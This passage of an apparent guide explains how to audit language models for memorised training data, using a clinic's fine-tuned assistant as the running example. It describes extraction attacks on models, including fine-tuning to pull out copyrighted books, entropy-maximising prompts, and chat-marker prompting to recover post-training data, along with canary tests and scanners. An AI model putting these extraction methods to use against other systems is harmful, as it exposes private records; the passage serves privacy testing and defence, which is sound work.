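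These results are weak evidence about whether an attacker could extract a ticket that appears once in a fine-tuning set, because popular books are widely copied and quoted, and the researchers picked titles they expected to be able to extract. The attacker also needs to know how the text begins, which is easy for a published novel but not for a patient's message.

The researchers reported their results to the four companies in September 2025 and found that the method still worked on some of the systems three months later. All four models now have successors, and these scores may not apply to the newer models.

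Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested models of a similar age but combined the search for books with fine-tuning. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to write whole passages from short plot summaries. In the highest results, the models then reproduced 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, even though the prompts only described the plot. The longest exact passages were more than 460 words long.

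Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce books by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on synthetic text had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that the books were already in the models' parameters and that fine-tuning made them easier to extract. A clinic that fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat its query tests afterwards and include text its supplier may have used in the original training.

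### Making a model uncertain

With an open-weight model, a tester can also look for input that makes memorised text more likely. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) gave 500 repetitive tasks like those in the ChatGPT study to Llama 2 70B. The model abandoned 78% of them. When it then produced memorised text, the text usually came right after several steps in a row where the next token was very hard to predict.

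The researchers measured this uncertainty as entropy, where p is the probability of each possible next token:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 1 bit when two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and 10 bits when 1,024 tokens are equally likely. The researchers used the model's weights to search for short strings of tokens that maximized the average entropy. They then gave the model 500 of these strings and looked for exact 50-token matches in public training collections.

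Llama 2 70B produced memorised text in response to 22.2% of the strings, Llama 1 65B to 16.0% and OLMo 7B to 6.0%. With random tokens, the rates were 10.8%, 7.4% and 1.2%, respectively, so much of the effect didn't depend on the search.

The method worked less well on chat models. The researchers first had to weaken the models' chat training by fine-tuning them on mismatched questions and answers, and then found exact matches in 2.8% to 6.0% of outputs. The paper's introduction gives higher figures of 18.8% for Llama 3 70B and 10.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, but these allow up to ten wrong tokens in 50.

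Fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement on the chat version of Llama 2 70B. After fine-tuning, random tokens produced exact matches in 2.4% of outputs and the specially chosen strings in 3.0%, a difference of three outputs in 500.

Ko and colleagues suggest that a period of high uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of extraction. Their evidence comes from one model and one type of task. The claim can't be true of extraction in general, because a model given the real opening of a memorised passage may continue it with near certainty from the first token. The method is most useful to a developer who has the weights and wants to find memorised text without guessing which records to try.

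### Recovering post-training data

Most of the methods above recover text from a model's general training. The clinic's tickets would enter the model later, during post-training, when developers teach it to follow instructions, hold a conversation or solve particular kinds of problem. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can reveal post-training data too.

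Chat models receive text in a layout with special markers that show who is speaking. Developers normally introduce these markers in post-training, so the model associates them with the data from that stage. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can control the layout. Researchers gave OLMo 2 13B little more than the marker that opens the user's turn, with no question after it, and the model wrote a question and answered it.

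The researchers did this a million times and compared the results with the 939,000 examples from the first stage of OLMo 2's post-training, which are public. They needed the examples only to check the output, so an attacker could generate the same text without them.

At first, the researchers compared 100,000 outputs with the training examples by edit distance:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

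They required a similarity of at least 0.9, a threshold Google had used for Gemini 2.5, and found almost no memorisation. But this measure rejected some outputs that a person would recognise as copies. In one case, the model reproduced the question, correct answer and worked solution of a multiple-choice maths problem, but changed the incorrect options and a few labels, and the similarity was only 0.70. Longer outputs also tended to score lower.

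The researchers therefore compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, and an identical pair scores 1. The maths problem scored 0.986, above the threshold of 0.95. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching had missed at least nine-tenths of the data they could extract.

That estimate depends on what counts as a copy. The researchers chose the 0.95 threshold by reading examples, and two maths exercises of a common type can be very similar without either being a copy of the other. Embeddings are a sensible choice for judging whether someone could reuse a developer's training data. The researchers trained another model on about 930,000 extracted examples, and it came close to the original on most of eight benchmarks, although it scored 0.50 for following instructions, compared with the original's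 0.66.

For private records, a high embedding score is much weaker evidence. A real ticket about knee pain and an invented one could have almost the same meaning but different names and phone numbers. The clinic could use embeddings to find the tickets most similar to each output and then check whether the personal details match exactly.

The team also recovered exact questions from the reinforcement learning data of another open model, Open-Reasoner-Zero. This was unexpected because reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers and doesn't directly train it to reproduce the questions. The probability of the model generating some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during this training.

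This method doesn't apply directly to commercial services, because they control the chat layout. But someone who copied the clinic's fine-tuned model from storage could use it to generate text in the layout of the tickets without knowing how any real ticket begins. The risk would be greatest if the clinic had trained the model to predict the patients' messages as well as the staff's replies.

### What automated scanners check

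Scanners can send hundreds of prompts to a model and flag suspicious replies, but they use much simpler checks than the studies above:

| Tool | What it sends | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA | Passages from well-known books and news articles with a name or the ending missing | Whether the reply contains the expected words |
| Giskard, an open-source testing library | Prompts that a language model writes to suit the application | Whether a language model judges that the reply discloses sensitive information |
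| ZAP with a prompt list such as Fuzz AI Files | Ready-made requests for private data | Little by itself; the tester reviews the replies |

Other tools search replies for patterns such as email addresses and card numbers. These checks can show that a reply came from the clinic's tickets only if the clinic supplies the tickets for comparison.

A flagged reply, or hit, therefore does not by itself show that a model has exposed its training data. A model may fill in a missing name from a famous novel because it was trained on reviews of the book rather than the book itself. It can also generate a fake phone number or card number in the right format. A real ticket may have come from the retrieval store rather than the training data, and a language model used to judge replies may classify an invented patient as real.

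A model may invent details even when researchers have good reason to expect real ones. Nasr and colleagues searched 15,000 ChatGPT outputs for personal information and checked what they found against their web corpus. They confirmed it in 85.8% of the outputs that seemed to contain some. In the other 14.2%, the information may have been invented or come from pages outside the corpus.

For each hit, the tester should save the exact prompt, the reply, the time and the model version, and rule out the retrieval store as the source. The clinic can then search its tickets for the most distinctive details. If a scanner reports 40 phone numbers, the clinic might find only three of them in its tickets, and one of those could be the number of its own reception desk.

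## What can planted records show that real ones cannot?

If the clinic's assistant outputs a phone number from a real ticket, the tester can't be certain the model learned it from that ticket. The model may have produced the number by chance, or the number may also be on a web page that the supplier used for general training. A planted record removes both doubts because a model is extremely unlikely to guess it and no other source contains it.

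Before training starts, the tester adds an invented record, called a canary, that contains a random secret. For the clinic, this could be a ticket from a patient who doesn't exist, with a nine-digit reference number as the secret. After training, the tester checks whether the model gives that number a higher probability than other nine-digit numbers put in its place.

The tester gives an invented patient one of a billion possible reference numbers, and nothing in ordinary language makes one number more likely than another. If the model outputs the right number, it almost certainly trained on the planted record. The same digits might appear on an unrelated web page, but not as that patient's reference number.

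A computer should generate the number at random, because people tend to choose dates and patterns. The tester should also keep canaries out of the retrieval store and never paste a complete one into the chat window. Otherwise, the model could output the number without having memorised it.

### The exposure measure

A model can memorise a canary without ever producing it, so testers need a more sensitive measure than counting outputs. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) proposed one called exposure. The tester puts each possible secret in turn into the same sentence, calculates the probability the model gives each version, and sorts the versions from most to least probable. The planted secret's position in the list is its rank.

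exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

The result is in bits, and each extra bit means that the rank has halved. A nine-digit number gives these scores:

| Rank out of a billion | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 bits |
| 1,000 | 19.9 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 bits |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 bit |

Without the model, an attacker would need about 500 million guesses on average to find the number. An attacker who has the model can try numbers in order of the probability it assigns them, starting with the highest, and would find a canary of rank 1,000 on the 1,000th guess.

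Carlini and colleagues trained a small model on 5 MB of financial news, to which they had added the sentence "The random number is 281265017". The planted number ranked first out of a billion possible numbers and was about 15 times as probable as the next one. Most of the runners-up they list differ from it by only one or two digits.

Even so, greedy decoding would not have produced the number from the words before it, because the most probable first digit was 0. High exposure is therefore evidence of memorisation, but it doesn't prove that an attacker can extract the secret. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of canaries in fine-tuning, measures recovery separately for this reason, and uses the ranking to detect slight increases in probability that don't appear in generated text.

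### What an unmemorised canary scores

A canary that the model hasn't memorised can land anywhere in the list, so it will usually score more than zero. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculates that these canaries score about 1.44 bits on average, with a median of 1 bit. The average is higher because a few canaries land near the top by luck and score highly. Jagielski prefers the median because these outliers affect it less.

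The more canaries a tester plants, the more likely it is that at least one will score highly by chance. The chance that an unmemorised canary scores at least x bits is one in 2ˣ, which is one in eight for 3 bits and about one in 1,000 for 10 bits. If a tester plants 100 canaries and the model memorises none of them, the chance that at least one scores 10 bits or more is about 9%. A tester who reports only the highest score could mistake that result for a leak.

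Calculating a billion probabilities takes too long with a large model, so testers usually compare the canary with a random sample of alternatives. With a sample of 1,000, the score can't exceed about 10 bits, even if a full ranking would give 29.9. Carlini and colleagues get around this limit by fitting a curve to the sample's probabilities and using it to estimate how many of the untested alternatives would rank above the canary.

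A test report should state the number of candidates. A score of 10 is the maximum in a test with 1,000 candidates, but it means a rank of about a million in a test with a billion.

### Early results

The largest test in *The Secret Sharer* involved Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which had been trained on the emails of millions of users. The researchers planted phrases of five or seven random words between one and 10,000 times and trained the full model on a billion sequences of words.

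The rarest canaries showed no sign of memorisation. After 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only 10, far too low for the researchers to extract the phrase. This score means that the phrase ranked above all but about one in 1,000 alternatives. The researchers describe the phrase as 1,000 times more likely than a random alternative, but exposure measures rank, not probability.

By contrast, a translation model trained on a smaller dataset of 100,000 English-Vietnamese sentence pairs fully memorised an invented social security number after four insertions. The clinic, with only 10,000 tickets, is closer to this case, although both models were of an older type than today's chat models.

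Canaries can also help developers choose how to train a model. Carlini and colleagues trained two models to almost the same accuracy with different settings, and one memorised much more than the other. Nine appearances in the training data were enough for a canary to be extracted from the model that memorised more. The clinic could fine-tune its assistant with several settings and choose the version with the lowest exposure among those that work equally well.

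The usual check for overtraining would not have prevented the problem. Developers often stop training when a model's predictions on held-back text stop improving. In one of the experiments, exposure was highest at exactly that point.

### Designing a set of canaries

The tester has to decide how many canaries to create, how often to repeat each one, how closely they should resemble real records and which to keep out of training. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) created 6,000 canaries of each type. They planted a random half among the Enron emails and held out the other half as controls. At ten copies each, the planted canaries replaced 6.4% of the training emails. The researchers used this many because they wanted clear statistical results, but they note that developers may prefer fewer canaries in a model that people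 will use.

The held-out canaries show how often the model completes a canary it was not trained on. Mitchell and colleagues run the prefix test on every canary, with a 50-token prefix and a ten-token suffix. They then subtract the number of held-out canaries the model completes from the number of planted canaries it completes. If the model completes 400 planted canaries and 25 held-out ones, the difference is 375.

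Repeating a canary makes it easier to detect, but testers can infer little from a canary with ten copies about a ticket that appears once. According to *Just Fine-tune Twice* (2022), canaries planted once scored below 3 bits, even in models trained without privacy protection. Testers therefore plant some canaries more often than others. Mitchell and colleagues used one, three, ten and 30 copies.

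How realistic canaries should be depends on the purpose of the test. Carlini and colleagues recommend canaries very unlike the other data for estimating the worst case, and more typical ones for estimating the average risk.

The clinic could write 100 invented tickets, each with a different patient, complaint and random nine-digit reference number. The tickets need different openings because the tester couldn't prompt for a particular number if the same opening led to many of them. Reference numbers are safer than phone numbers because a random phone number might belong to a real person.

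The tester picks 50 of the tickets at random to plant and holds out the rest. After fine-tuning, the tester ranks each ticket's true number against 999 random alternatives. The results might look like this:

| Copies planted | Tickets | Median exposure | Numbers completed by greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (held out) | 50 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One | 20 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Three | 20 | 7.2 | 1 |
| Ten | 10 | 10.0, the maximum | 7 |

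The tickets planted once show weak memorisation, since chance would produce a median as high as 2.4 in only about one test in 500. The tickets planted ten times show a practical risk, so the clinic should look for private details that recur in its real tickets, such as the phone number of a patient who writes every week. If the held-out tickets had scored well above 1, the tester would suspect a fault in the test, such as a held-out ticket ending up in the training file.

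The planted copies make up just under 2% of the training tickets. The clinic can check whether they have made the assistant worse by comparing it with a version fine-tuned without them, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* does.

### Stronger canaries

If a canary is hard to memorise, the test will underestimate how much a model can leak. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier audits had this problem because they relied on basic canaries, and develop more effective ones for fine-tuned models. Mitchell and colleagues describe one of these designs, which joins two tokens that each appear exactly once in the fine-tuning data but never together. *ContextLeak* (2025) concludes from Panda and colleagues' work that canaries with tokens absent from the training data seem to be the easiest to memorise.

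No patient would write a ticket like that, so it may be hard to persuade the clinic that the result applies to its own data. Mitchell and colleagues try to make canaries that are unusual but plausible. They have the model they are about to fine-tune write emails at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens appear more often. At a temperature of 0.8 the text is fairly ordinary, and at 3 it looks almost random. The method uses no private records, so staff can read and repeat the canaries freely.

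The researchers planted these canaries in the fine-tuning data for Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. They scored each canary c by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability:

score(c) = log P(c after fine-tuning) − log P(c before fine-tuning)

Subtracting the second term corrects for text that was already easy to predict. The test then measures how well the scores separate planted canaries from held-out ones, which is a form of membership inference.

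The best canary depended on the attack. Canaries sampled at high temperatures worked best for membership inference. Those sampled at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5 worked best for recovering the missing ten tokens, beating random tokens, real emails and a template filled with invented personal details. Random tokens were also weak in the membership test unless the researchers repeated them 30 times. A clinic that mainly fears extraction should therefore use canaries that read something like real tickets.

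Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, instead add a string of ten tokens to the start of 1% of the real records and compare it with 256 strings that the model never saw. This design needs no invented records, but a high score shows that the model memorised the added string, not necessarily the private text after it.

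### Canaries in synthetic text

Suppose the clinic wants to share data with researchers without releasing its real tickets. It could fine-tune a model on the tickets, have the model write 10,000 artificial ones and publish only those. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) used canaries to test whether such synthetic text still reveals what was in the original data.

Researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on film reviews and, separately, on news articles. Each of 1,000 canaries had a 50% chance of going into the training data. The model then generated a synthetic dataset as large as the original. In the attack, the researchers used only this synthetic text to infer which canaries they had planted.

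The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted canary gets a higher score than a randomly chosen held-out one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The paper's summary reports 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news articles, while the highest values in the detailed results are 0.74 and 0.68. An attacker with access to the model's output probabilities scored between 0.91 and 0.999.

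Synthetic text still leaked, but much less than the model did. The researchers had to repeat a canary eight to 16 times as often to make it as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model.

Searching the synthetic text for the canaries would have missed this. An average of 4.9 four-word sequences from each planted canary appeared somewhere in the synthetic reviews, compared with 4.1 from each held-out canary. The best attack instead relied on small changes in how often pairs of words occurred together.

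The strangest canaries are the easiest to detect in a model, but they were the hardest to detect in synthetic text. A model asked for an ordinary film review rarely writes near-random words, even if it has memorised them. Meeus and colleagues therefore combined an ordinary opening with an unusual ending. With a 30-word opening, the AUC for reviews was 0.76, against 0.67 for canaries with no ordinary opening and 0.74 for entirely ordinary ones. The advantage was less consistent for news articles. A 20-word opening gave the best result (0.72), but a ten-word opening did worse than both canaries with no ordinary opening and entirely ordinary ones.

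Mitchell and colleagues later built a stronger attack by fine-tuning a second model on 100,000 synthetic emails and testing that model for the original canaries. The attack could also recover the endings of some canaries. The clinic should therefore run a canary test on its synthetic tickets before publishing them.

### Models that trained without canaries

After training, a tester can sometimes use random strings that were already in the data. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi et al., 2025) suggests cryptographic keys, shortened web addresses and hashes, which are fixed-length codes calculated from a file. The tester can generate any number of new strings in the same format and rank the real one against them, as with a planted canary.

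If the clinic's booking system gives each appointment a long random code, those codes could serve the same purpose as planted strings. Codes that count upwards or contain the date would not work, because a model could partly predict them. Even with random codes, the tester cannot control how often each one appears or whether another source contains it.

### Following secrets through AI services

Planted secrets can also show who reads the data that customers send to AI companies. HD Moore, a researcher at the security company Dragos, describes a test of this in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). From July to November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts containing trackable secrets to widely used AI services.

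*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each fake secret was a password, a unique web address, a reference to a private code repository or a key to an empty Amazon cloud account. The team sent each secret in only one prompt, to one provider, and controlled the systems that would record any attempt to use it.

Schneier (2026), in *Privacy Violations in LLMs*, quotes the main findings:

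- Someone used secrets from the prompts to try to get into the team's test systems and cloud accounts. The team concluded that data from at least three AI providers had leaked.
- On a marketplace for AI services, several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools, without breaking into anything.
- Some providers appeared to ignore customers' privacy settings or their own policies. Prompts sent to US providers reached Chinese AI organisations, and one link turned up in a company's internal chat in China.

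KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many AI providers, removed three of those providers.

The study tested how companies handle prompts, not whether models memorise training records. Moore's team watched for people or programs using the secrets, so no model had to reproduce them. As with 302.ai's chat logs, the findings don't show that anyone trained a model on the prompts.

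An attempt to log in with a key planted in a prompt is strong evidence that somebody misused the prompt. A visit to a planted web address is weaker evidence, because software may open links automatically. A planted secret does not always identify the company at fault, since some providers passed prompts on to others. Unused secrets are little evidence that a prompt was safe, because a thief may copy the prompt and ignore the key in it.

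The clinic could check its supplier the same way, by putting a unique web address in a few test chats and watching for visits. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* proposes a related use, in which website owners place unique strings on their pages to find out which web scrapers supply data to which language models.

### Limits of planted records

Someone has to plant a canary before training, so an outside tester can't use one to examine a finished commercial model. The clinic can plant canaries in its own tickets but not in the web pages its supplier used for general training.

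The clinic also has to choose which model to test. Carlini and colleagues train a separate test model with the same settings as the final one, which keeps the canaries out of the product but means paying for training twice. Mitchell and colleagues prefer to plant the canaries in the final model, because the test then measures the model that people will use. However, the assistant could then show an invented patient's details to a real patient.

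Data cleaning can remove canaries before the model trains on them. A program that deletes duplicates may leave one copy out of ten, a quality filter may reject random text, and masking software may replace the secret number. *Just Fine-tune Twice* examined this effect by varying how many of ten canaries a detector caught before training. The tester should count the canaries in the final training file, because a low score is not evidence about memorisation if the model never trained on them. Masking that also covers patients' real numbers is a useful protection, but the tester should report it separately from the memorisation result.

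Canaries may also leak more or less easily than real records. A random number has no connection with anything else in the data, whereas a patient's name, street and illness may appear together in several tickets and in news reports. The measure covers only the exact secret, so it can't detect a model that reveals a patient's diagnosis in different words. Carlini and colleagues found that a model predicting text one character at a time memorised random digits more readily than random words, so a test with reference numbers could overstate the risk of leaking a patient's written description of an illness.

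## When does a matching output show memorisation?

A matching output can have four explanations other than memorisation. The text may have been in the model's input, a search may have supplied it, the model may have invented a record that happens to match a real one, or the text may have been easy to predict. Predictability is the hardest to rule out, because the tester has to measure how often the model produces similar text it never trained on.

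Suppose the clinic's assistant writes a message with a patient's name, a sore knee and an appointment on 14 March, and staff find a ticket with the same details. The tester could make these checks:

| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The details were in the input | Read the complete input, remove any matching details and try again |
| A retrieval store or web search supplied them | Turn off both and repeat the prompt in fresh sessions |
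| The model invented them | Search the training tickets for the details, then search as many tickets that the model never saw |
| They were easy to predict | Compare the text's probability with that of similar text from outside the training data |

### Text from the input

The tester needs to see everything the model received, because many chat services add a system prompt, earlier messages and notes from previous conversations to what the user types.

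A model's ability to repeat its input is not evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia articles from its training data and 3,000 from after its training, and asked it to repeat them. The model repeated 70.1% of the training articles' openings exactly and 70.6% of the later ones.

Prompts can also supply the text less obviously. One published method searches for a string of tokens that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the string is shorter than the sentence. With a version of this method, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But they also got it to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The search found a 22-token prompt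 for the 23-token remark, and the prompt contained several of the remark's words.

### Text from a search

One rerun with retrieval off is not enough to rule out memorisation. If the model produces a ticket from its parameters one time in ten, a single rerun will miss it 90% of the time, and the tester needs 29 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it. A better test compares how often the ticket appears with retrieval on and off. If it appears in 40 of 100 replies with retrieval on and in none of 100 with it off, the retrieval store is almost certainly the source.

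If a service doesn't let customers turn retrieval off, the clinic can make a test copy of the retrieval store, change a small detail in the ticket, such as the appointment time, and repeat the prompt. If the reply contains the new time, the model copied the ticket from the store. For web searches, the tester can check the service's log of the pages it opened.

### Invented text that happens to match

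Chance matches are more common than one might expect. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 tickets, and 12 of them share a surname and a complaint with a training ticket. If the tester compares the same 1,000 with an equal number of real tickets written after training and finds 11 matches, most of the original 12 are probably due to chance.

Even a phone number can match by chance. If all the clinic's patients share an area code, the other seven digits allow ten million possible numbers. With 10,000 different patients' numbers on file, one in every 1,000 possible numbers belongs to a patient, so 1,000 invented numbers would produce about one match. A phone number together with the right patient's name is much stronger evidence of memorisation.

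### The matched comparison

To rule out predictability, Cooper and colleagues compare each record with matched controls. These resemble the record in source, length and style but were not in the training data. The comparison works like this:

1. The tester chooses the records to test, called candidates, and decides where to split each one into a prefix and a suffix.
2. The tester chooses controls by the same rules and splits them in the same way.
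3. Before looking at any results, the tester sets a false-positive rate, which is how often the test may claim memorisation for text the model never saw.
4. The tester scores candidates and controls with the same model, prompt layout and sampling settings. The score is usually the probability of the suffix after the prefix.
5. The tester sorts the control scores and uses them to set a threshold.
6. The tester claims memorisation only for candidates that score above the threshold, and makes no claim about the rest.

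The threshold comes from a conformal test, a statistical method that judges a new item by its rank among known ones. Each candidate gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) ÷ (number of controls + 1)

With 999 controls and a false-positive rate of 1%, the results would be:

| Controls that score at least as high | p-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
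| 0 | 0.1% | Claim memorisation |
| 6 | 0.7% | Claim memorisation |
| 9 | 1.0% | Claim memorisation |
| 10 | 1.1% | Make no claim |

The threshold is therefore the tenth-highest control score, and a candidate has to beat it. A tie is not enough.

If the model had not been trained on the candidate, the candidate would be like any of the 999 controls. It would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top ten would be 1%.

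The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. The lowest possible p-value is 0.1% with 999 controls and about 2% with 50. A tester who had only 50 controls and wanted a false-positive rate of 1% could therefore never claim memorisation.

### Choosing controls

The clinic can get good controls by picking 999 tickets at random before training and leaving them out of the training data. In a canary test, the held-out canaries serve as the controls. The clinic should leave out all of a patient's tickets together, because a control is useless if the model trained on a nearly identical message from the same person.

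Tickets written after training are easier to obtain but may differ from the training tickets, for example by mentioning a new doctor or a winter flu outbreak. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) cites research on this problem in earlier tests of membership inference, where a program that only counted words could tell training text from later text almost perfectly without using the model. The clinic can run a similar program on its candidates and controls. If the program separates them easily, the controls are a poor match.

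Newer text can also contain older text. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls included material from before the model's training cutoff. The model may have memorised such a control and given it a high score, which can raise the threshold and make the test too strict. Controls that are less predictable than the candidates lower the threshold and lead to false claims of memorisation, which are usually the worse error.

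### What the false-positive rate covers

The 1% rate is an average over all the sets of 999 controls the tester might have drawn. The true rate for a particular set can be higher, but if the tester draws the controls independently and their scores don't tie, it will be below about 1.6% for 95% of sets.

The 1% false-positive rate also applies to each candidate separately, so if the clinic tests 10,000 tickets and the model has memorised none, about 100 will still pass. Cooper and colleagues therefore subtract the false-positive rate from the share of candidates that pass, and call the result the calibrated memorisation rate. If 240 of the clinic's tickets pass, the calibrated rate is 2.4% − 1% = 1.4%, or about 140 tickets.

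The tester cannot say which 140, although the highest-scoring tickets are the most likely. A tester who wants to avoid any false claims needs far more controls. Cooper and colleagues calculate that it would take about five million to keep the chance of even one false claim among 5,000 passages to 0.1%. They mention the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure as a more practical option for testers who want a list of memorised records. It limits the expected share of false claims in the list.

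### Results on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, dated from January 2021 to December 2023, and 5,000 controls from 2024. With greedy decoding, the exact-match rates were:

| Suffix length | Training text | False-positive floor from the controls | Floor as a share of the training rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | About 24% |
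| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | About 5% |

A tester who looked only at the training text would report that the model had memorised 7.54% of the short suffixes, though predictable text could account for about a quarter of those matches. For the long suffixes, the match rate on control text is very low, but probably still too high, because the only control the model reproduced turned out to contain older text.

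The researchers also scored each suffix by its probability and set a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 95% to count as memorised, whereas a 50-token suffix needed only about one in 112,000. Short suffixes produce many more matches, but those matches are much weaker evidence of memorisation. The calibrated memorisation rate was 1.06% for the 10-token suffixes and 2.64% for the 50-token ones.

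The results also support the usual rule that a 50-token suffix must have a probability of at least 0.1% to count as memorised. Only two of the 5,000 controls exceeded this threshold, and both contained text from before the cutoff. The rule was therefore strict enough for this model and this kind of text, but it may not be for a clinic whose tickets are full of standard phrases.

A few contaminated controls can change the result a great deal. With 5,000 controls, the strictest possible rate is about 0.02%. At that rate, removing the 12 contaminated controls raised the calibrated rate from 0.44% to 3.06%.

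### A dispute over short matches

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* used fine-tuning and plot summaries to extract books. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the study's main results are invalid. Cooper objects that its measure counts matches far too short to be evidence of memorisation, that its prompts may give away some of the text, and that it makes no comparison with text from outside the training data.

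These are serious objections to the study's highest figures, 85–90% of a book, because nobody knows how much of that consists of false matches. They are weaker against its longest exact passages, since a plot summary or a lucky guess could hardly produce an exact match of more than 460 words. The near-failure of fine-tuning on synthetic text is also some evidence against Cooper's view, but a test on novels published after the models' training would be more convincing.

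### Memorised but not extractable

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, treat memorisation as a property of the model and extraction as its visible result. The amount memorised and the amount extracted can differ greatly.

Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data, using a newer book by the same author as the control for each. The control for *The Hunger Games*, for example, was Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, published in 2025. That novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was probably in the training data, so the researchers removed the quotations.

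They could not use the conformal test here, because overlapping passages from one book are not independent samples. They set the threshold at the highest score of any remaining passage in the control book, so these results have no false-positive rate. The table gives the share of each book that lay in 50-token suffixes above its threshold:

| Book | Share memorised | Share at least 100,000 times above the threshold |
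|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

In the fourth book, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, only one passage beat the threshold, so there was effectively no evidence of memorisation.

The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95% certainty, which at 1,000 queries a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. In practice, nobody will see this suffix in an output, even though the model has memorised it.

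Cooper and colleagues therefore propose two conditions for calling a sequence extractably memorised. It must pass the threshold from the matched comparison, and the model must be almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of queries. Their example of 100,000 queries per passage requires a probability of at least about 0.003% per query. By this standard, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word, or 18.7% allowing up to five edits.

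The clinic should report both figures. A patient whose ticket is memorised but not extractable is fairly safe from people using the chat window. But someone who had copied the model's weights and already knew most of the ticket would not need the model to output it. They could calculate the probability the model assigns to each possible diagnosis and see which is highest.

### Can a model complete text it never trained on?

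Two groups of researchers have questioned whether extraction shows memorisation at all. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by deleting text and training again:

1. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens from educational web pages.
2. They found 151,598 passages in the training data that the model could complete exactly, producing the last 25 tokens from the first 25.
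3. They deleted these passages wherever they appeared word for word.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and repeated the test.

The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. This seems to be a serious problem for treating a completed passage as proof that it was in the training data.

The researchers then picked a few of these passages at random, searched the training data for similar text, and found near-copies of every one. Many of the surviving passages came from templates, such as web pages on family history that change only the surname. In a stricter version, they deleted any text that shared five or more tokens in a row with one of the passages, which removed about 31% of the training data. A new model trained on the remaining data could complete only about 1% of the passages, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

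*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the exact-deletion experiment with a different model, OLMo-2-1B. Again, many of the passages the model could complete were software licences and other standard text, which tends to exist in many slightly different versions.

Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies count as training data. This is a good answer to the 40% result given the findings of Liu and colleagues' own search, although that search covered only a few passages. The remaining 1% is a problem of predictability, which a matched comparison can address if the controls contain similar patterns.

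Liu and colleagues ran another experiment, which the reply doesn't cover. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a news article, and made as many as 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version of the experiment, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original exactly after being fine-tuned on the damaged copies. None of the copies was within a few edits of the original, so by the usual definition the original was not in the training data.

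Together, the copies contained all of the text. Liu and colleagues had designed them for this purpose, and found no case where ordinary training data had the same effect. The experiment matters most to someone trying to prove that a company held an exact copy of a particular file. It matters less to a patient whose message appears in a reply, because they have lost their privacy whether or not the company held an exact copy.

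If a patient asks the clinic to delete a ticket, deleting that one file and retraining may not stop the assistant from completing the ticket, because the training data may still contain near-copies. The clinic also has to find those, such as a follow-up message that quotes the original.

### Extraction without memorisation

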